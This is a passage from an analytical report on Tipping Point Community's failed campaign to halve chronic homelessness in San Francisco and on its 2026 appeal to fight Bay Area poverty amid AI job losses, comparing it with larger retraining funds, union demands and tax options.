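Tipping Point also helped open Hummingbird Valencia, a centre with 28 overnight beds for homeless people in a psychiatric crisis, and funded a study that the city used to plan how many treatment beds it needed. It helped launch Rising Up, a campaign for homeless young adults that came before Tipping Point's own Youth Homelessness Initiative. Rising Up and All Home, a regional policy group, later received $25 million from Joe Gebbia, a co-founder of Airbnb, according to Tipping Point Community's *An update from the Chronic Homelessness Initiative*.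 If Tipping Point's early support helped attract that donation, it was a good use of a fairly small part of the budget.

### How many people the campaign housed

Tipping Point has published several figures for the number of people housed. The largest appears in its 2024 announcement of the final evaluation, headlined *San Francisco's Largest Private Homelessness Investment Houses Over 7K People*. That figure is a poor measure of what Tipping Point's own grants achieved, because it includes everyone the city and all its nonprofit partners placed in housing during the campaign.

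| Number | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 595 | Chronically homeless people the campaign helped into supportive housing |
| 373 | People it helped to move from supportive housing into other flats |
| 1,700 | Placements in supportive housing through programmes Tipping Point launched |
| 7,767 | Chronically homeless people housed by the city and all its partners |

The 595 people are less than 8 per cent of the 7,767. Tipping Point Community's *Reducing Chronic Homelessness in San Francisco* gives the figure of 1,700, which may include people whose rent the city was paying by then. Tipping Point says this figure exceeded its goal, but the goal was 1,400 new homes, and the same home can be used for several placements as tenants come and go.

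If all 595 people would otherwise have stayed homeless, the 2022 count would have been about 3,290 instead of 2,691. This is an upper limit, because the city would have housed some of them anyway. The grants could have noticeably reduced the city's total, but they were never likely to halve it.

### Why the number still rose

Tipping Point underestimated how many people would become chronically homeless. The original plan was for the city and its partners to house 5,500 people and for the number of chronically homeless people to fall by about 1,100, which allowed for about 4,400 more people becoming chronically homeless in the meantime. They housed 7,767 people, but the number rose by about 550, which implies that about 8,300 became chronically homeless, nearly twice as many as planned for. This calculation is rough because the campaign and the counts cover slightly different periods, and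 it ignores people who died, left the city or became homeless again after being housed.

Tipping Point Community wrote that placements "far exceeded the original goal", but that goal was based on the underestimate. The Urban Institute also projected how many people the city would have to house each year to halve chronic homelessness. In 2021 the city housed 121 fewer people than the projection called for, and in earlier years the shortfall was more than 500.

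#### The pandemic and public money

The largest increase in chronic homelessness, of 892 people, came between the 2017 and 2019 counts, before the pandemic could have caused it. The pandemic did slow the work afterwards. Social Security offices closed, for example, so people struggled to get the documents they needed to move into supportive housing.

Mission Local (2022) attributed the fall in homelessness since 2019 to heavy investment in housing and to hotel rooms that the federal government paid for. The hotel rooms help explain why 15 per cent fewer people were sleeping outside, but they are a weaker explanation for the fall in total homelessness, because people living in hotels at government expense still count as homeless.

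San Francisco spent more than $2.8 billion on homelessness between 2016 and 2022, according to a Hoover Institution analysis that The Chronicle of Philanthropy cites. Tipping Point's spending was less than 4 per cent of that. In 2018 voters also approved Proposition C, which created a fund that supplied a third of the homelessness department's budget by 2023–24. Public money probably accounts for most of the placements and most of any real fall after 2019.

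Even so, the next count of chronic homelessness was 11 per cent higher, although Cobbs had predicted in early 2023 that it would "drastically go down". The San Francisco Department of Homelessness and Supportive Housing estimated in 2024 that about three people became homeless for each one it helped to find a home.

#### What Tipping Point thinks went wrong

Cobbs told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that his organisation had paid too little attention to preventing homelessness and had underestimated how long it would take to win city agencies' trust. The budget supports his first point, since Tipping Point spent nearly seven times as much on creating housing as on prevention.

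The Urban Institute criticised how the campaign began. Tipping Point announced it before building strong relationships with the city's homelessness department, which was less than a year old and had similar goals. It then annoyed city employees by describing part of its purpose as "optimizing the public sector". Some were reluctant to share data because they didn't know how Tipping Point would use it. Relations improved later, partly because Tipping Point organised weekly meetings where city staff and nonprofits could sort out problems with the Flex Pool.

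Bad relations may have delayed some programmes, but they can't have caused thousands more people to become homeless. The shortage of affordable housing is a much better explanation, and a charity with $100 million could do little about that shortage.

#### Homelessness since the campaign

In July 2023 the city adopted a more modest goal of cutting total homelessness by 15 per cent in five years and halving the number of people sleeping outside. Tipping Point tracks its progress on a public dashboard, according to Tipping Point Community's *San Francisco Urgently Needs Real Solutions to Address Homelessness*.

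The results so far are mixed. Lurie, who ran Tipping Point when the campaign began, announced as mayor that 22 per cent fewer people were sleeping outside in January 2026 than two years earlier. The total number of homeless people fell by 4 per cent, according to the San Francisco Office of the Mayor's *Mayor Lurie Announces San Francisco Has Reached Lowest Level Of Unsheltered Homelessness*, to about 8,000, which is more than in 2022. Newman (2026) reported in *Citywide count shows number of S.F. homeless children increased 27%* that the number of homeless children rose by 27 per cent over the same two years. The mayor's preliminary figures don't include a separate figure for chronic homelessness.

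### How the 2026 appeal differs

Anyone could check whether the earlier campaign had worked, because Tipping Point set a numerical target and a deadline and paid outsiders to report on its progress. Tipping Point deserves credit for publishing an evaluation that said the campaign had failed. The 2026 release gives no target for the region, and Tipping Point has so far announced an outside evaluation only for the Opportunity Fund.

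After missing a public target, Tipping Point may have been wary of setting another. Promising to cut Bay Area poverty by some percentage would repeat the mistake of 2017, since rents, wages and government benefits could easily outweigh the effect of its grants. But Tipping Point could promise results that its grantees have more control over, such as how much more their trainees earn three years later than similar people who didn't get a place. A target for the number of people trained would be much less useful. In San Francisco, the city and its partners housed 2,267 more people than planned, and chronic homelessness still went up.

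The new programmes will also need someone to keep paying for them. Tahanan and the Flex Pool outlasted the campaign because the city agreed to cover their running costs when it had new money from Proposition C. Tipping Point is now raising money partly because governments are cutting funding.

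## How the sum compares with the need and with larger funds

Tipping Point raised $40.3 million, or about $22 for each of the 1.8 million Bay Area residents in or near poverty. Assuming training costs $10,000 a person, the money would train about 4,000 people, or 0.2 per cent of those residents. Many of the 1.8 million are children or retired, however. If half of them could use job training, the money would train 0.4 per cent of that half.

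### What $40 million can buy

The training programmes that researchers have tested in trials give a range of prices around the assumed $10,000.

| Programme | Cost per person | People $40.3 million would cover |
|---|---|---|
| WorkAdvance | $5,200 to $6,700 | 6,000 to 7,700 |
| Project QUEST | a little over $10,000 | just under 4,000 |
| Year Up, excluding what employers pay | $11,600 | 3,500 |
| Year Up, full cost | $28,290 | 1,400 |

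Consumer prices have risen by roughly 40 per cent since WorkAdvance ran in the early 2010s, so $40 million might cover 4,300 to 5,500 people in a similar programme today. All these figures assume that Tipping Point spends everything on training. If half the money went to housing for young people, stipends and software for nonprofits, the rest would put about 2,000 people through a $10,000 course.

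Even if 4,000 trainees succeeded, the region's poverty figures would barely change. If each trainee belonged to a family of three and the new job lifted the whole family out of poverty, 12,000 fewer people would be poor. By the ordinary annual estimates, the number of people in poverty rose by about 130,000 between 2022 and 2023.

Cash would reach more people than training. The hypothetical couple with two children were $1,715 below the poverty line, and $40.3 million would close a gap of that size for one year for about 23,500 families, or 94,000 people. Most poor families are further below the line, so the money would reach fewer of them, and they would all need it again the following year. Training is worth its higher cost per person only if the pay rise lasts, as it did for Project QUEST's participants.

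#### Public money in the same region

The six counties have just under 2 per cent of the country's population. If they bore that share of the $1 trillion in ten-year federal cuts that Tipping Point cites, they would lose about $1.8 billion a year, and $40.3 million would replace about eight days of that loss. Their true share could be well above or below 2 per cent, but a gala could not make up the loss at any plausible share.

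Public spending on job training is harder to add up, because it reaches people through community colleges, local workforce boards and welfare offices. One small federal programme, the new Workforce Pell Grants, should cost about $320 million a year nationally. The Bay Area's share by population would be about $6 million, the same as Tipping Point's employment grants in the year to June 2025. The region's community colleges, which do much of the public vocational teaching, spend far more than that every year.

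### Larger funds with the same aim

Several larger efforts to prepare workers for AI began in 2026, but their lead over Tipping Point's $40 million looks smaller when funding is measured per person they aim to serve.

| | Committed | Population of the area | Per resident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tipping Point | $40.3 million | 6.3 million | $6.40 |
| Raise Us | over $735 million | about 340 million | $2.20 |
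| OpenAI Foundation | $250 million | about 340 million | $0.70 |
| New York's AI Jobs Institute | $10 million of public money | about 8.5 million | $1.20 |

The OpenAI Foundation could spend some of its money abroad, which would make its figure lower still, and New York's excludes private donations.

#### Raise Us

Gina Raimondo, a Democrat and former US commerce secretary, and Eric Holcomb, a Republican and former governor of Indiana, launched Raise Us in June 2026 with more than $500 million. Its first partners included Amazon, Microsoft, Bank of America, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation. By late October it had commitments of over $735 million towards a goal of $1 billion, according to *RAISE US, new group to help steer AI-era workforce* (Allen, 2026). Apple, AT&T, the Bezos family, Google and Walmart had joined. The commitments run over several years and the group keeps individual donations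 private, so outsiders can't tell how much it can spend in any one year.

The $500 million effort begins in Arkansas, Connecticut, Maryland and Utah, where state governments and employers will test policies together. Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI join $500 million AI jobs push* lists wage insurance, incentives for companies to retrain workers instead of laying them off, AI career coaching, and short credentials. The group also plans a paid service year for high school graduates and help for displaced workers who want to start a business.

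Wage insurance differs most from what Tipping Point funds. When people lose a job and take one that pays less, it covers part of the difference for a limited time. The federal government used to offer a version to workers aged 50 and over who had lost jobs to foreign trade. It paid half the difference, up to $10,000 over two years. Under those rules, a clerk who went from $52,000 a year to $40,000 would have received $6,000 in the first year and $4,000 in the second.

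*Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (2024), by Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive, compared workers on either side of that scheme's age limit. Eligible workers found jobs sooner and earned more in total over the following years, and the scheme appeared to pay for itself. It cost at most $10,000 per worker, about the price of a place at Project QUEST. It suits a clerk in her late fifties, who has little time to earn back the cost of a long course. But it doesn't help people who have never had a good wage to insure, and Tipping Point's grantees serve many of them.

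Paying employers to retrain staff could prevent some layoffs, but companies can also claim for people they were going to keep. Suppose a state pays $5,000 for each worker retrained, and an employer claims for 100 people but would have dismissed only 20 of them. The state has then spent $500,000 to save 20 jobs, or $25,000 a job. Good pilots would need a comparison group of employers that did not get the offer.

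The short credentials look least promising because the federal experiment with grants for short courses raised completion but not earnings. Axios cites a study of 23 million participants in federal workforce programmes, which found that retraining rarely moved people into jobs less exposed to automation. The finding also matters for Tipping Point, whose first area of investment depends on moving people into such jobs. However, the federal programmes were mostly less selective and less closely tied to employers than the sector-based courses Tipping Point prefers.

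Raise Us had little to report by the end of October beyond money and partners. It had brought more than 50 leaders from technology, unions, universities and government to a meeting at Brown University. Its announced goal is an amount of money to raise, rather than a number of workers to place in new jobs.

#### The OpenAI Foundation

The nonprofit that controls OpenAI committed an initial $250 million in May 2026, according to Allwork.Space's *OpenAI’s Nonprofit Arm Pledges $250 Million To Help Workers* (2026). The money is for research on how AI affects jobs, support for workers and communities facing displacement soon, and new ways to share the economic gains from AI. The foundation plans to run some programmes itself. Unlike Tipping Point, it is interested in using AI to simulate how whole economies might change.

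It promised to announce its first initiatives later in 2026 but set no target for the number of workers it would help. It has since become a partner in Raise Us. Some of the $250 million may also be part of the $735 million, but Raise Us doesn't publish what each donor gives.

The foundation owned 26 per cent of OpenAI's business after a restructuring in 2025, a stake then worth $130 billion. The commitment is about 0.2 per cent of that. Using shares in an AI company to help displaced workers makes some sense, because the shares should be worth most if AI takes over much of the work people do. But the foundation hasn't tied its spending to the number of people who lose their jobs, so workers can't count on more help if job losses are high.

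The foundation goes furthest beyond Tipping Point in its aim to share the gains from AI. A training charity tries to get particular people into better jobs, while a new way to distribute income from AI could help people who can't work or whose wages stay low despite training. The foundation has the money to try this with thousands of people, but so far it has described the aim only in general terms.

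#### New York's AI Jobs Institute

New York is training low-income people to work with AI, whereas Tipping Point wants many of its trainees in jobs that AI can't easily do. On 22 October 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul announced a training centre in Queens, which the nonprofit Pursuit will design and run. The city and state are investing $10 million, and private funders including Google.org, Wells Fargo and the utility Con Edison will cover its operating costs. Gioino (2026), in *No city employs more tech workers than New York*, reports a target of up to 40,000 people by 2032.

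The public money comes to $250 a person, about a twentieth of the cost of the cheapest WorkAdvance place. Private donations will raise that figure, but probably not by enough to put everyone through Pursuit's main AI course, which lasts 630 hours. Training 40,000 people that way in six years, with 25 to a class, would require about 100 full-time classes running at once. So far 400 to 500 people have gone through Pursuit's AI training, including its shorter workshops. Most of the 40,000 will presumably get something much shorter than the main course.

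Pursuit reaches the people it is meant for. It says half its participants receive public assistance and 60 per cent have no four-year degree. It also claims more than $1 billion in lifetime wage gains, which must be largely a forecast, since the organisation dates only from 2012. New York State's announcement has no target for jobs or wages, so the state could meet its goal for 40,000 people even if few of them found better work. Tipping Point would run the same risk if it published a headcount target without one for jobs or wages.

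The jobs New York chose are also riskier than healthcare jobs. Gioino cites Census Bureau research showing that graduates in subjects exposed to AI, such as computer science, have found fewer jobs and earned less since ChatGPT's release. Pursuit trained people for software jobs until about three years ago and now updates its course every week. That flexibility is useful, and Tipping Point's longer courses in nursing or electrical work can't match it. But a qualification from a course that needs weekly updates may also lose its value quickly.

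### Whether donors should lead the response

Much of the private money for retraining comes from companies that sell AI or use it to automate their own work. Axios reports that Google is putting $50 million into the skilled trades and Meta $115 million into a programme that guarantees a data-centre job. Anthropic's Claude Corps will cost more than either. Amazon has spent over $1 billion on retraining while speeding up the automation of its warehouses.

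One objection is that charity is discretionary. A clerk who loses her job has a right to unemployment insurance if she meets the conditions. If she applies for a charity's course, it may be full, she may fail the screening, or the donor may have moved on to another cause. Companies can also pay for training without giving up any freedom to replace workers, a freedom that unions in the South Bay want to limit.

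#### The South Bay coalition

On 1 September 2026 dozens of workers gathered outside San Jose City Hall to launch the People's Tech Coalition, a group of unions, community organisations and youth groups. The coalition wants more control over the data employers collect about workers, limits on AI tools, and a say before employers introduce new technology, according to San José Spotlight's *South Bay coalition wants to protect workers from tech* (2026). Similar groups elsewhere in California, including the labour councils for Alameda and Contra Costa counties, belong to the statewide People's Technology Coalition, which published *Bossware Comes to California*, a report on software that monitors and manages workers.

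The coalition's complaints come largely from people in jobs AI has not replaced. Tajinder Singh, a security officer and union board member, said employers tracked guards through phone apps and cameras in their cars, and that "it feels like being in jail." Grocery workers are more worried about self-checkout. UFCW Local 5's *Local 5 Joins with Silicon Valley Unions, Community Groups* says staff often have to oversee ten or more machines at a time while doing other work.

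Maria Noel Fernandez, who runs the labour group Working Partnerships USA, and Jean Cohen of the South Bay Labor Council set out specific rights for workers in San José Spotlight (2026). Employers would have to tell workers before introducing a monitoring or AI system. A person would have to review any machine's recommendation to discipline or fire someone. Workers could also see and correct the data held on them, and could appeal.

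These demands matter for Tipping Point's trainees because a course can get someone into a hospital or security job but can't influence the software that sets her shifts. Fernandez and Cohen give the example of a hotel worker whose schedule an algorithm keeps changing without accounting for her workload. For a parent who has to book childcare, unpredictable hours can undo much of the benefit of a higher wage.

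The coalition's first campaign was for Senate Bill 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", which would stop employers from using AI to discipline or dismiss workers without human oversight. Working Partnerships USA has since called the outcome a "win", although it complains that the bill leaves out rideshare drivers. The bill is about how an employer decides to fire a particular person, so a company could still close a whole department because AI had made it unnecessary, provided a human made the decision.

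San Jose's public unions are seeking stronger protection in their contract talks, asking the city to guarantee that it won't use new AI tools to reduce its workforce. Santa Clara County, also under pressure from unions, is studying how its departments use AI before it writes new rules. The guarantee San Jose's unions want could protect existing staff at no cost to donors. It would do little for people who are already unemployed, and might make it harder for them to get city jobs if the city responded by hiring less. Most low-paid workers in California don't belong to a union, so they would depend on state law.

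#### Public insurance and taxes on AI wealth

Governments could instead raise unemployment benefits. In 2025 California's unemployment insurance paid at most $450 a week, usually for up to 26 weeks. Over a full year, that rate would come to $23,400, about $4,700 less than the Bay Area's 2023 poverty line for one adult.

Raising unemployment payments would cost far more than most charities could afford. About 49,800 Californians from occupations highly exposed to AI claimed unemployment insurance in October 2026. Paying that one month's claimants an extra $100 a week each for 15 weeks would cost about $75 million, nearly twice what Tipping Point raised. The state would also struggle to limit the increase to people who lost their jobs to AI, because employers rarely record why a job disappeared.

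Fernandez and Cohen list taxes, wages and rights as ways to share the gains from technology. California already taxes profits on shares as ordinary income, at rates of up to 13.3 per cent. Fore (2026), in *There are now more centimillionaires at Anthropic than all of L.A*, puts the gain to Anthropic's staff from its stock-market listing at $430 billion. If staff sold shares worth a tenth of that and paid 10 per cent of the proceeds in state tax, California would collect $4.3 billion, more than a hundred times Tipping Point's total. Legislators would decide whether any of it went to low-income workers.

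A tax on the value of shares that people still hold could raise more, and sooner, but share values are unstable. Anthropic's value fell from $1.5 trillion to $1.175 trillion in a day, according to *AI people are very, very, very, very rich* (Smith, 2026). Someone taxed on the first figure might owe tax on wealth they no longer had. Very rich people can also move to another state to avoid the tax. These are reasons to design the tax carefully more than reasons to rely on donations, which also fall with the stock market.

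#### What donors can do before governments act

Raimondo argues for private money mostly because she does not have "a lot of hope for bold action by Congress in the next few ..." (Boak, 2026, *One of the Democratic Party’s brightest stars is co-founding a group*). Raise Us therefore wants to test policies in the states that Congress could copy when it does act. Those policies could eventually include changes to taxes and education as well as training.

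Tipping Point's Flex Pool supports this argument, because San Francisco took over the rent subsidies once donors had shown that the scheme worked. Charities can also defend existing public funding. The California EDGE Coalition helped protect $25 million in state apprenticeship money, as much as the Sobratos gave. It is hard to know how much of it the state would have kept anyway, but a small grant for lobbying may sometimes do more than a much larger grant for courses.

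The argument works only if donors report their failures and don't steer the conclusions. A group that relies on AI companies and large employers may find it easier to recommend retraining than restrictions on layoffs. Raise Us has taken two sensible precautions. Its policy lab accepts no corporate money, and its advisory board includes Liz Shuler, who heads the country's main union federation, and the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, whose payroll study is central to the debate about young workers.

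Donors are well placed to pay for experiments and for help that governments are slow to provide, but they are a poor main source of support for people who lose their jobs. If Goldman is right that most AI layoffs will come in a recession, people will need help just when share prices are low and donors feel less rich. The federal government can borrow in those years, but charities mostly can't.

### Cobbs's appeal to the newly rich

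On 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Cobbs asked people who had made money from the listing to give locally. The $40.3 million raised in May is less than 0.01 per cent of the $430 billion that Fore reports.

Smith quotes an estimate that about 5,300 employees would hold an average of $62 million each if Anthropic were worth $2 trillion. After the first days of trading, Smith put the value, counting all the shares the company has promised, at about 80 per cent of that, which would make the average about $50 million. If every employee gave a thousandth of that average to Bay Area anti-poverty groups, the groups would receive about $265 million. Recent recruits have much less than the average, but still several million dollars each on this estimate. Fore's total is too large for employees alone on these figures and probably includes the founders.

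Most of them couldn't have answered Cobbs's call right away. Many employees can't sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring 2027, according to James Pollard of the Associated Press. Tipping Point's 2027 gala may therefore be the first good test of whether the listing has brought it new donors. Employees have an added incentive to give, because Anthropic matches their gifts of shares with its own stock.

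Anthropic's founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their equity, a pledge worth $112 billion at the listing price. The pledge is not binding, and they have not said when they will give or to whom, according to Focal News' *Anthropic's Seven Cofounders Pledge 80% of Equity* (2026). Anthropic also plans to put 5 per cent of its shares into a public benefit fund. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy at the Urban Institute, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

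Bay Area charities will have strong competition for whatever money does arrive. Many people in AI are interested in effective altruism, a movement that urges donors to give where their money does the most good. Its usual priorities include global health, animal welfare and AI safety. GiveWell, which uses the same standard to recommend charities, estimates that some of them save a life for roughly $5,000. A donor who takes that estimate seriously will find it hard to justify spending twice as much to train one medical assistant in Oakland.

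The best case for giving locally is that people who have gained from a boom owe something to neighbours who are worse off because of it. Tipping Point Community made part of this case in May, when it wrote that demand from the AI sector was driving up housing costs across the region. There is still little evidence of how much rents have risen as a result. But a donor doesn't need a precise figure to feel some responsibility for the place where she lives and works, and few people give all their money to a single cause.

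The gifts announced around the time of the listing were for other purposes. The US Treasury secretary said at least one Anthropic co-founder would give to Trump Accounts, a federal savings programme for children. Anthropic's $50 million fund at the San Francisco Foundation is closer to what Cobbs asked for, since its grants will focus on San Francisco, but the company announced it nine days before Cobbs's appeal.
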